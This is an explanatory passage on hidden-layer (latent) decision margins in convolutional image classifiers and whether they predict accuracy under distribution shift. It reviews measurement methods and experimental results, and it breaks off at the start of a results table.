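# Decision margins inside convolutional networks as a predictor of accuracy under distribution shift

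## What are latent margins and distribution shift?

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. An image's margin is the size of the smallest change that would make the classifier assign it to a different class. Researchers can measure that change in the pixels or in the intermediate values that the classifier computes from them. A margin measured in the intermediate values is called a latent margin. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a classifier and the data it receives afterwards, such as when a classifier trained on sharp photographs has to classify blurred ones.

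People who train a classifier can check its accuracy on data like the training data, but they often have no labelled examples of the data it will receive later. Computing a margin requires only the classifier and its training images. If margins helped predict accuracy after a shift, people could use them to choose between classifiers before the shifted data arrived.

### From pixels to logits

Most research on latent margins uses convolutional networks, which are chains of layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and at each position each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. A simple non-linear step follows, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. The next layer processes the resulting numbers, called activations, much as the first processed the pixels. The final layer computes one weighted sum of activations, called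 a logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights until the answers on a set of labelled images are mostly right. The design remains current, and *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes ConvNeXt, a modern example, as matching the performance of transformers, the main rival design, while using convolutions throughout.

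In a small example, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained a network on radar images of 64 by 64 pixels, which gives 4,096 input values. Its last hidden layer has 256 activations, and it outputs ten logits.

A list of 256 numbers is a point in a space of 256 dimensions. Each layer's activations therefore define a space, called the layer's latent space, and each image's point in that space is its representation. Rainey and colleagues use "latent space" only for the last hidden layer. In work on margins, the term has to cover every layer, because an image can be close to a change in the network's answer in one latent space and far from it in another.

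### The decision boundary and the margin

Suppose a classifier labels points on a sheet of paper as red or blue, and the sheet has some red and blue dots on it. The decision boundary is the line where the classifier's answer changes, which is the set of points x where the two logits are equal, f₁(x) = f₂(x). The margin of a dot is its shortest distance to that line. Many different lines can put every dot on its correct side. They all have the same accuracy on the dots, though one may pass very close to several red dots while another runs down the middle of the gap between the two colours. With more than two classes, there is a boundary for each pair, and the one that normally matters for a given image is between the two classes with the highest logits.

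A deep network has such a boundary in each of its latent spaces. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, explain this by cutting the network at a layer. The part before the cut extracts features, and the part after it classifies them. The ties of that classifier form the boundary in the layer's latent space.

The boundary between two classes is flat in the space of activations that feed the last linear layer. If h is the vector of those activations, the two logits are w₁·h + b₁ and w₂·h + b₂. They are equal when (w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂) = 0, which is the equation of a plane (a hyperplane, in many dimensions). An earlier representation still has to pass through non-linear layers, so the points where the two logits are equal generally form a curved surface there. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks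 through transient chaos* (2016) analyzes how a hyperplane at the last layer becomes a curved surface when traced back to the input.

Researchers have mostly measured the curvature of decision boundaries in input space. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) followed a network's output along straight lines between images and found boundaries "far from linear". *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that, near natural images, the boundary is flat in most directions and strongly curved in a very few. The most detailed recent measurements are in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026). Around each of 100 small photographs, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew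 slowly from one direction to the next. In an ordinarily trained network, the change that altered the answer was still hard to see in the fiftieth direction.

They also found that the training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to fool it, moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it. Because margins don't simply rise and fall with test accuracy, measuring them can provide information that test accuracy doesn't.

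### Where the idea comes from

Margins became central to machine learning in the 1990s with the support vector machine, a classifier that picks the flat boundary that separates two classes and lies farthest from the nearest training sample. The distance from a sample to a flat boundary has an exact formula. Work on boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, later shifted attention from the closest sample to the distribution of margins over the whole training set.

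Margins are harder to define in deep networks. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) distinguished the output margin, a difference between logits, from the input margin, a distance in pixel space. The output margin is easy to compute. The input margin usually matters more in practice, because no change smaller than an image's margin can alter the network's answer, but finding it exactly for a deep network takes too much computation. They approximated it and extended the definition to any hidden layer. Jiang and colleagues then rescaled the distances so that different networks could be compared.

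Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, points out that the literature uses "margin" for all of these quantities, which is often confusing. He also notes that the relation between margins and accuracy on new data is well understood for support vector machines, but that deep networks have no comparable theory. The evidence for latent margins therefore has to come largely from experiments, so the choice of data matters a good deal.

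### Three kinds of shift

A network is trained on images from a source distribution and later evaluated on images from a different one, the target distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes shifts that preserve the labels from shifts that introduce new classes. A network that can only output "cat" or "dog" has no correct answer for an airplane, so accuracy is meaningful only under shifts that preserve the labels, as all three kinds below do.

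Processing and corruption are the simplest kind. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Each type had five levels of severity. Networks were scored by their errors relative to AlexNet, an early convolutional network whose score is 100 by definition, so lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, scored 76.7. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) reports 42.5 for its largest purely convolutional network, CPolyNeXt-L. These corruptions do not depend on the network, unlike adversarial changes, which an attacker computes for one particular network to reach its boundary by a short route.

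Networks lose more accuracy when the visual style changes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) collected 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 got 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those classes wrong, and 63.9% of the renditions. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) had earlier built a dataset of photos, art, cartoons and sketches for the same purpose. Newer networks have narrowed the difference without closing it. In the results of Wang and colleagues, CPolyNeXt-L correctly classifies 84.9% of ImageNet photographs, 54.5% of renditions and 41.8% of sketches, compared with 83.8%, 51.3% and 38.2% for a larger ConvNeXt. CPolyNeXt-L therefore loses 43 points between photographs and sketches. The same subtraction doesn't work for renditions because, as *Measuring Robustness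 to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) observes, the sketches have the same mix of classes as the photographs and the renditions do not.

The remaining kind of shift can occur even when the images look normal. It involves shortcut features, which predict the label in the source but not in the target. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, where there is no grass to help identify them. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that had learned to detect hospital-specific marks in X-ray scans, such as a metal token. The classifier could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital and how common pneumonia was there, but its performance fell at hospitals that had supplied no training scans.

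### Two gaps that share a name

Suppose a network is right on 99% of its training images, 84% of new images from the source, and 70% of images from a target. Its train-test gap is 99 − 84 = 15 points, and its source-target gap is 84 − 70 = 14 points. The two gaps are close by accident, since on a harder target where the network is right on only 55% of images, the source-target gap would be 29 points and the train-test gap would still be 15.

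The train-test gap measures how much the network gained from having already seen the training images, while the source-target gap measures how much it relied on regularities that hold in the source but fail in the target. Testing on new source images cannot reveal this reliance, because they contain the same regularities. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network was small and fully connected, since a convolutional one could not have used position as a shortcut. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

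Evidence about one gap is therefore not evidence about the other, but the two are easy to confuse because papers use similar terms for them. Jiang and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the train-test gap. Simon de Kergunic, Abecidan and colleagues (2024), in *Pick the Largest Margin for Robust Detection of Splicing*, use almost the same phrase for the source-target gap. They describe Jiang and colleagues' study as having tested the idea on "only two target distributions", which were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of small photographs. However, that study compared training accuracy with test accuracy within each set and used no shifted data in the sense used above. Mouton states that "generalization" can refer to matched, shifted or adversarial data, and that his own experiments on predicting it concern matched data.

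Two results from Hendrycks and colleagues show why the source-target gap deserves separate study but should not be read alone. Training ResNet-50 on heavily distorted copies of its images cut its error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, an improvement that source accuracy did not reflect, since error on photographs barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%. Adversarial training also shrank the gap, from 56.0 points to 43.5, but only because error rose more on photographs, to 25.1%, than on renditions, to 68.6%. Judged by the gap alone, this network was more robust than the ordinary one, even though it was less accurate on both sets of images.

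### Noticing a shift is a different task

Much research tries to detect unusual inputs so that a system can reject them or call for a human. This work often also uses latent spaces. Li and colleagues argue that detecting shifted data and generalising to it are separate goals, so a network won't necessarily do badly on inputs that look unusual in its latent space. They also argue that classifiers are poorly suited to detection. For example, a cat-dog classifier may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs.

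Rainey and colleagues tested the connection directly on shifted data. They trained 50 copies of their radar network on simulated images with heavy added noise. They counted an image as an outlier if its representation in the last hidden layer was too far from the nearest training representation, with the threshold set so that about 1% of the reference images would fail. In the four copies they examined closely, the test flagged 48% to 92% of simulated images without the noise as outliers, and the networks classified 91% to 99% of the whole set correctly. That accuracy is somewhat inflated, since 806 of the 1,345 noise-free images were clean originals of training images. On real radar images, the test flagged only 16% to 32%, yet accuracy was lower, at 69% to 87%. Across all 50 copies, the share of images that passed the test had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only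 one of four datasets, the real radar images, and that correlation was modest (0.36).

This is less surprising given that an outlier test of this kind measures distance to the training samples, while a margin measures distance to the decision boundary. A representation can lie far from every training sample and still be deep inside the correct region.

### The hypothesis

Simon de Kergunic and colleagues proposed a link between latent margins and accuracy on shifted data for networks that detect forged photographs. They reasoned that when a decision boundary runs close to the source samples, even slight changes to the data can carry a sample across it. The general hypothesis is that, among networks with the same source data and about the same source accuracy, those whose training samples lie farther from the decision boundary in latent space should lose less accuracy on the target.

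The condition on source accuracy is needed because a network that has barely learned its task has little accuracy to lose, so its gap can be small for that reason alone. The claim would be supported if a margin score, a single number summarising a network's margins, could be computed from source data alone and ranked networks in roughly the order of their target accuracy. This would be weak evidence if it held for only one target, and much stronger if it held for several targets covering more than one kind of shift.

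The claim is usually that networks with wider margins tend to have higher target accuracy, so a single network with wide margins and poor target accuracy would not refute it. It would be more damaging if margins failed to rank networks of equal source accuracy, or if a measurement that needed less computation ranked them just as well. If margins ranked networks correctly under blur and compression but failed whenever a shortcut feature stopped predicting the label, they would still be useful, but only to someone who already knew what kind of shift to expect.

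## How is the margin at a hidden layer measured?

To test the hypothesis, researchers compute a margin score for each network. They measure each training image's distance to the decision boundary at one or more layers, then combine these thousands of distances into one or a few numbers. Neither step uses target data, so the score is the same whether the network later receives matched or shifted data.

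### The exact margin

Let h be an image's representation at a layer, and let f₁(h) and f₂(h) be the logits that the later layers compute from it for two classes. The exact margin is the length of the smallest displacement δ that makes the two logits equal:

d(h) = min ‖δ‖, subject to f₁(h + δ) = f₂(h + δ)

The length ‖δ‖ is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the activations. Elsayed and colleagues also allow other measures, such as the largest change in any one activation.

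The boundary is curved at most layers, so no formula gives its nearest point. A search can find a point on the boundary, but it can't easily rule out a closer one.

Hidden layers make the search harder because they can be much larger than the input. In the networks Mouton studied, an image had about 3,000 input values, while the largest convolutional layers had 512,000 activations. For an earlier experiment on input margins, he ran a general-purpose optimiser on 10,000 training images per network, with a separate search for each competing class. This took about 8.9 million searches per dataset, spread over 240 processor cores. He judged the same method infeasible for hidden layers.

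### The linear approximation

Elsayed and colleagues avoid the search by replacing the curved boundary with a flat one. Write g(h) = f₁(h) − f₂(h) for the difference between the two logits, so that the boundary is the set of points where g is zero. The gradient ∇g(h) is a list of how fast g changes as each activation changes. For a small displacement,

g(h + δ) ≈ g(h) + ∇g(h)·δ

The logits tie when the right-hand side is zero, which requires ∇g(h)·δ = −g(h). The size of a dot product is never greater than the product of the two lengths, so δ must be at least |g(h)| / ‖∇g(h)‖ long. A displacement that points directly along the gradient, or directly against it, achieves this minimum. The approximate margin is therefore

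d(h) ≈ (f₁(h) − f₂(h)) / ‖∇f₁(h) − ∇f₂(h)‖

The formula divides the gap between two logits by how quickly that gap can shrink as the hidden layer's activations change. Both quantities take little compute, because backpropagation, which is already used in training, calculates gradients efficiently. If the layers after it are linear, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, as in a support vector machine.

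Jiang and colleagues take the first class to be the image's true class and the second to be the highest-scoring of the others. They keep the sign of the difference, so a misclassified image has a negative margin. But the runner-up doesn't always have the nearest boundary. If the runner-up trails by 2 with a gradient of length 1, its boundary is at distance 2, while another class that trails by 3 with a gradient of length 3 has its boundary at distance 1.

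### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a and b, and the rest of the network is linear, with a logit difference of 3a + 4b − 5. An image represented as (2, 1) has a logit difference of 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the margin is 5/5 = 1. Moving a distance of 1 against the gradient leads to (1.4, 0.2), where the logit difference is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0.

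Suppose the layer's weights and biases are multiplied by 10 and the next layer's weights are divided by 10. If the non-linear step only replaces negative sums with zero, every activation becomes ten times as large and every logit stays the same. The representation is now (20, 10), and the logit difference is 0.3a + 0.4b − 5, which is still 5. The gradient has length 0.5, so the margin is 5 / 0.5 = 10. This is ten times the earlier margin, although the network classifies every image exactly as before.

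To remove this effect, Jiang and colleagues divide each margin by the square root of the layer's total variation, which is the sum of the variances of all its activations over the training samples. If the original layer has a margin of 1 and a total variation of 4, the normalised margin is 1/√4 = 0.5. Multiplying the activations by 10 raises the margin to 10 and the total variation to 400, so the normalised margin is still 10/√400 = 0.5. Dividing by the total variation without taking the square root would not work, because the result would fall from 0.25 to 0.025.

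### From many distances to one score

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of activations for each of its filters. One layer in Jiang and colleagues' networks has 192 filters and a 16 by 16 grid, which makes 49,152 activations. Researchers flatten the grids into one long vector and calculate distances and variances as they would for any other layer. They also have to decide whether to measure before or after the layer's non-linear step. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel measured after it in *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023).

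Many networks have residual connections, which carry activations past one or more layers and add them back in later. The approximation still works in these networks because it needs only a gradient, and Jiang and colleagues applied it to residual networks with 32 layers. However, it matters where researchers cut the network. Everything the later layers receive passes through a cut between two blocks of layers, but a displacement inside a block changes only part of it, because the rest travels along the connection that skips the block.

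Because networks differ in depth, Jiang and colleagues measured margins at the input and three evenly spaced hidden layers, which gave every network the same number of measurements. They discarded misclassified images, partly because they wanted to take logarithms of the margins, and the margins of those images are negative.

They then described the distribution of normalised margins at each layer by five numbers: the median, the first and third quartiles (Q1 and Q3), and two fences, which in a box plot separate ordinary values from outliers. Mouton puts the fences at Q1 − 1.5(Q3 − Q1) and Q3 + 1.5(Q3 − Q1). If the quartiles are 0.5 and 2, the fences are −1.75 and 4.25. Jiang and colleagues clip the lower fence, since a correctly classified image can't have a negative margin. Their formula for the upper fence is probably a misprint, because it would always give the largest margin in the set.

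The first five moments of the margins were also tried as an alternative to quartiles, with the matching root taken of each: the average margin, the square root of the average squared margin, and so on. Higher moments are hard to estimate reliably from a sample because a few very large margins can dominate them.

Jiang and colleagues used these statistics in a regression to predict the train-test gap. They got their best results with the logarithms of the statistics, which put more weight on small margins. On a log scale, an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one from 1 to 2.

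Simon de Kergunic and colleagues wanted a number that forensic analysts could use to compare trained forgery detectors, rather than a prediction of the gap itself. Their margin score is the sum of the summary statistics, each raised to a power α:

M_α = Σ μᵢ^α

Each μᵢ is one statistic from one layer included in the score. Two versions of the score were tested, the plain sum M₁ and the sum of squares M₂, because a higher power makes the differences between networks larger. For a single layer with the statistics 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.25, M₁ is 7.75 and M₂ is about 23.3.

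| Study | Layers | Statistics per layer | How they are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Input and three hidden layers | Median, quartiles and fences, or five moments | Linear regression, with or without logarithms |
| Mouton, when ranking networks | First, last, three evenly spaced, or all | Mean | Average over the chosen layers |
| Simon de Kergunic and colleagues | All, one at a time, or first and last | Median, quartiles and fences | Sum of powers |

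### How accurate is the approximation?

The logits may not be equal at the distance the linear formula gives. Suppose a layer has one activation, a, which is always positive, and the logit difference is a² − 1, so the boundary is at a = 1. For an image at a = 1.1, the true margin is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.21/2.2, or about 0.095. For an image at a = 3, the true margin is 2 but the formula gives only 8/6, or about 1.33. The formula can also overestimate the margin. If the logit difference is √a − 1, an image at a = 4 has a true margin of 3, but the formula gives 4.

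Applying the formula repeatedly reduces the error. The DeepFool algorithm, designed to find small changes that make a network misclassify a sample, uses the formula to choose a direction, moves the sample that way, and repeats from the new position. Mouton changed it to take smaller steps and to step back if it crossed the boundary. In a check on input margins, his version found closer boundary points than the general-purpose optimiser had, though it may still have missed closer ones.

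Mouton compared this search with the linear formula on ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ten trained on CINIC-10, another collection of small photographs. He measured the margins of 500 training images per network, both at the input and at the first convolutional layer. The formula overestimated the average input margin on all ten CIFAR-10 networks, and its estimates at the hidden layer were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low. It was much closer on the CINIC-10 networks, though it slightly and fairly consistently underestimated the margin at the hidden layer. For individual images, the formula was accurate when the margin was small and became less reliable as the margin grew.

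These errors are large enough to change the order of some networks, but correcting them barely improved predictions of test accuracy. Mouton scored the predictions with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Across eight groups of networks, the average correlation between hidden margins and test accuracy was 0.51 with the linear formula, 0.53 when the search took large steps, and 0.52 when it took smaller, more precise ones. The margin calculations for this comparison took about two weeks on one graphics processor, mostly for hidden layers.

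The linear formula therefore seems good enough for ranking networks by their accuracy on matched data. A more accurate margin might still help on shifted data, but the formula is most accurate for images close to the boundary, which are the images most at risk from a shift if the hypothesis is right.

### When the last layer tracks the input

The margin can be computed exactly at the input to the last linear layer, because the boundary between any two classes is flat there. If the two classes have scores f₁ and f₂ and weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the distance to the boundary is (f₁ − f₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this easily computed margin could replace the input margin. If so, a system could identify images that are easy to attack without running an attack on each one.

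They used an even simpler quantity, the difference between the two highest logits. This is proportional to the distance to the decision boundary in the last latent space if all the class weight vectors are equally far apart. They call a network margin-consistent if ranking images by this difference gives the same order as ranking them by input margin.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 networks, most of them convolutional, that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For each network, they used a search to estimate the input margins of 10,000 test images. The rank correlation between input margin and logit difference was between 0.68 and 0.85 in 30 of the networks. It was only 0.28 and 0.43 in the other two, which were trained with methods that directly enlarge the input margin. The researchers then trained a small extra network to estimate input margins from the last hidden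 layer's activations, which raised these two correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. The last hidden layer therefore contained information about the input margin that the logit difference did not capture.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when the layers before the last one preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. Limiting how much those layers stretch distances isn't enough, because they can still compress some distances much more than others, which can change the order of the images by margin.

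These results don't show that last-layer margins reflect input margins in every network, because all the networks tested had gone through adversarial training. The test images also came from the same distribution as the training images, and the authors left other distributions to future research. They warn that very long training can pull all the representations of a class towards a single point, which could erase the differences between images.

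Margin consistency also concerns the order of images within one network, whereas the hypothesis about shift concerns differences between networks. Suppose one network's layers double distances and another's multiply them by ten. An image with an input margin of 3 in the first network would have a latent margin of 6, and an image with an input margin of 1 in the second would have a latent margin of 10. Both networks could be perfectly margin-consistent, but their latent margins would put the two images in the wrong order. Normalisation might correct some of this, but Ngnawé and colleagues did not test it.

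### What each choice can distort

Dividing by the square root of the total variation cancels a change of scale only if the change affects the whole layer equally. In the worked example, suppose a and b each have a variance of 2. Multiplying only a by 10 and dividing its weight in the next layer by 10 again leaves the network's answers the same, but the margin becomes about 1.25 and the total variation becomes 202, so the normalised margin falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. An activation that varies widely but has no effect on the logits also lowers the normalised margin, because it adds to the total variation without changing the distance to the boundary.

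Mouton trained fully connected networks with a single hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Wider networks were more accurate on new digits from the same source and had larger input margins, but their normalised hidden margins were smaller. Without normalisation, the hidden margins stayed roughly constant beyond a certain width. He suspects that normalisation caused the decline, which would make it risky to compare normalised margins between networks whose layers differ in size.

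Discarding misclassified images can make a worse network look better. Suppose one network has margins of 0.2, 0.4, 1, 2 and 3 on five images, and another has the same margins on the last three but misclassifies the first two. The median is 1 for the first network and 2 for the second, because the two misclassified images are discarded. This hardly matters when networks classify almost all their training images correctly. It could matter for the forgery detectors, since Simon de Kergunic and colleagues included any detector with a source accuracy of at least 75%.

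The average margin depends on which images are in the training set. In another experiment on MNIST, Mouton replaced 20% of the training images with random noise but kept their labels. The networks memorised the noise, and their accuracy on new digits barely changed. But the noise images had smaller input margins than the real digits, which lowered the average. Two equally accurate networks could therefore have different average margins because their training data differ.

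The margin score depends heavily on the images farthest from the boundary. In the earlier example with statistics of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.25, the upper fence contributes 55% of M₁ and 77% of M₂. A network could get a high score because some of its images are very far from the boundary, even if many others are close to it. The linear formula is also least reliable for large margins. And an unclipped negative lower fence increases M₂ because it is squared.

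Measuring after the non-linear step can produce displacements that no image could cause. If that step replaces negative sums with zero, activations can never be negative, but the formula allows negative values. In the worked example, an image at (3, 0.1) has a margin of 0.88, and the nearest boundary point is about (2.47, −0.60), which the layer can't produce. The nearest boundary point without negative activations is (1.67, 0), about 1.34 away, so the formula understates the image's distance from a change of class.

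The choice of layers can matter more than any of this. Mouton found that it strongly affected how well hidden margins ranked networks on matched data, and that there was no way to know in advance which layers would work best for a given group of networks.

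## Do hidden-layer margins predict accuracy on data like the training data?

The hypothesis that margins predict accuracy on shifted data grew out of experiments on matched data, where the training and test images come from the same distribution. Simon de Kergunic and colleagues took their summary statistics from the best known of these experiments, by Jiang and colleagues. Neither that study nor later work on the same question measured accuracy after a shift, so the results don't show whether margins predict the gap between source and target accuracy.

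### Predicting the gap from twenty numbers

Jiang and colleagues trained 756 networks in three groups. The first group was 216 nine-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They differed in width, in whether the training images included cropped and flipped copies, and in whether they used batch normalisation, which keeps a layer's activations on a similar scale during training. They also differed in their use of two common safeguards against memorising, dropout (which switches off random activations during training) and weight decay (which penalises large weights). Some were trained on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong.

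The second group was 216 ResNet-32s (residual networks with 32 layers), also trained on CIFAR-10. The third was 324 ResNet-32s trained on CIFAR-100. The train-test gap ranged from 1 to 35 points in the first group, from 6 to 13.5 in the second, and from 1 to 75 in the third.

The researchers described each network by 20 numbers, which were the median, quartiles and fences of its normalised margins at the input and at three hidden layers. A linear regression then predicted the gap:

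predicted gap = a₁ log μ₁ + a₂ log μ₂ + … + a₂₀ log μ₂₀ + b

Each μ is one of the margin statistics. The regression coefficients a and the constant b minimize the sum of squared errors across the networks in the group.

R², a standard score for such a fit, is 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when the predictions are no better than predicting the average gap for every network. Extra statistics always improve a regression's fit to the networks used to build it, so Jiang and colleagues reported adjusted R², which lowers the score for each statistic used. With 216 networks and 20 statistics, an R² of 0.946 becomes an adjusted R² of 0.94.

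Adjusted R² was 0.94 for the nine-layer networks, 0.87 for the ResNets on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for those on CIFAR-100. The researchers also fitted the regression to 90% of the networks in a group and predicted the gaps of the other 10%, repeating this until they had predicted the gap of every network. The average R² on these unseen networks was 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96 respectively, so the fitted relationship carried over to similar networks.

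The same five statistics, taken from output-layer margins divided by a measure of the size of the network's weights, gave an adjusted R² of only 0.73 for the nine-layer networks. Leaving out the normalisation of the hidden margins made less difference than one might expect, with adjusted R² still at 0.89, 0.82 and 0.95.

A network can have a small gap between training and test accuracy because it has learned very little. Jiang and colleagues gave some networks heavy weight decay, which lowered training accuracy and so narrowed the gap. Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 went as low as 12%. They did not report how well training accuracy alone would have predicted the gap.

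They also ran a version of the regression that kept misclassified images, with their negative margins, and predicted test accuracy instead of the gap between training and test accuracy. Adjusted R² was 0.91, 0.98 and 0.92. Test accuracy is closer to what someone choosing a network wants to know, but negative margins also reveal how many training images the network gets wrong.

### One layer or several

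Jiang and colleagues repeated the regression with the five statistics from one layer at a time. The scores below are adjusted R².

| Layers used | Nine-layer networks, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Early hidden layer | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Middle hidden layer | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Late hidden layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
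| All four | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The late layer was the best single layer for both groups trained on CIFAR-10 but the worst for the group trained on CIFAR-100. The last two columns are for the same architecture, so the most informative layer evidently depends on the data as well as the network.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that a single layer is not enough. Their evidence for this is weakened by the fact that the regression on all four layers used 20 statistics, while each single-layer regression used five. When they kept only the four most useful of the 20 statistics, adjusted R² was 0.89, 0.54 and 0.93. The 0.54, for the ResNets on CIFAR-10, is much closer to the 0.44 of the best single layer than to the 0.87 of the full set. Much of the improvement in that group therefore came from using more statistics, and it's hard to say how much came from using more layers.

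The evidence for measuring margins at hidden layers, and not only at the input, is stronger. For the ResNets on CIFAR-10, input margins had almost no predictive value, with an R² of 0.02 on networks not used to fit the regression. Jiang and colleagues also plotted the margins of three nine-layer networks with close to 100% training accuracy but test accuracies of 55%, 71% and 85%. The hidden margins were larger in the most accurate network than in the least accurate one, while the input margins were slightly smaller.

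### Why a good fit is not a rule

Before the regression can predict a network's generalization gap, it must be fitted to a collection of similar networks whose gaps have already been measured. This fit sets the weight and sign of each statistic.

For the nine-layer networks, 12 of the 20 coefficients are positive, whereas one might expect all of them to be negative if larger margins simply meant smaller gaps. The statistics are correlated, so no single coefficient means much by itself, but the mixed signs show that the regression also uses the shape of the margin distribution. In the CIFAR-100 group, for example, the coefficient at the early hidden layer is −14.3 for the third quartile and +9.95 for the upper fence. Of two networks with the same third quartile, the one with a longer tail of very large margins would therefore get the larger predicted gap.

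One set of coefficients did work for all three groups together, with an R² of 0.93 on unseen networks. But those networks came from the same three groups, so this does not show that the coefficients would work on a new dataset or architecture.

Mouton fitted similar regressions to eight other groups of 32 to 96 networks each. The fits were unstable when there were few networks. In the worst case, he fitted 20 statistics to 21 networks, and the average R² on unseen networks was about −2,215. He then kept only the third quartile and the upper fence at each hidden layer, leaving six or fewer statistics. R² on unseen networks was between 0.63 and 0.93 in six groups, and 0.38 and 0.30 in the other two. Input margins did much worse on average, and their R² was below zero in three groups.

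The forgery study's margin score instead weights every statistic equally, which assumes that larger values are better at every layer. The high R² values of Jiang and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about whether such a score should work. Experiments that ranked networks directly by their margins are a closer precedent.

### Ranking networks without a fit

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared many proposed measures. Its margin measures used output margins, usually combined with the size of the weights, and Mouton reports that they generally predicted poorly. The study also introduced stricter ways to score a measure, and a public competition adopted one of them the following year.

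In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) invited teams to propose measures that predict how well a network does on unseen data. Teams received trained networks and their training images, and had to rank the networks by the gap between training and test accuracy. All 550 networks had a training accuracy of at least 99%, so ranking by gap was practically the same as ranking by test accuracy, and no network had a small gap merely because it had learned little. The networks were divided into eight groups, called tasks. Teams could develop their measures on tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5 (there was no task 3), and the organisers ranked the teams by their average score on tasks 6 to 9, which the teams had not seen.

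The score was designed to detect measures that succeed by coincidence. Suppose wide networks in some task are more accurate and also have larger margins. Margins would then rank the networks in the whole task well, even if they could not predict which of two equally wide networks was more accurate. The scoring method therefore groups networks that share two training settings, such as width and batch size. It compares pairs within these groups and calculates how much information the measure's ranking of each pair gives about which network has the larger gap. It repeats this for every choice of two settings and keeps the lowest result, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score ignores sign, so a measure that ranked every pair backwards would also get 100.

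Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry and two margin measures they also submitted. The winning entry multiplied two quantities, neither of them a margin: the spread of each class in latent space relative to the distance between classes, and how often the network misclassified the average of two training images from the same class.

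They summarised normalised hidden margins in a single number, without regression. They measured these margins on altered training images because two networks with equal margins on the original images might have different margins on slightly unfamiliar ones. One version of the measure used blends of training images, and the other used images with changes such as flips, zooms and altered contrast.

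The table gives their scores and the scores of two measures that Mouton and colleagues tested later. These are the average hidden margin at the first convolutional layer, measured on unaltered images, and Mouton and colleagues' own constrained margin.

| Task | Winning entry (no margins) | Hidden margins, blended images | Hidden margins, other alterations | First-layer margins, unaltered images | Constrained margins |
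|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 47.3 | 44.6 | 37.7 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 43.2 | 47.2 | 34.7 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 34.6 | 22.8 | 19.1 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 44.0 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 30.5 |
| 7 | 12.6 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 25.9 | 20.8 | 15.3 | 23.7 | 51.5 |
| Average, 6 to 9 | 22.9 | 13.9 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 27.0 |

Both of Natekar and Sharma's margin measures beat their winning entry on all four development tasks. On the hidden tasks, only the blended version beat that entry, and only on task 7, so someone choosing by the development tasks alone would have picked the wrong measure.

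Rank correlations are easier to interpret because they also show when a measure ranks networks in the wrong direction. Mouton and colleagues calculated rank correlations between average margin and test accuracy, using up to 5,000 training images per task.

| Task | Images | Networks | Test accuracy (%) | Input | First hidden layer | All hidden layers | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
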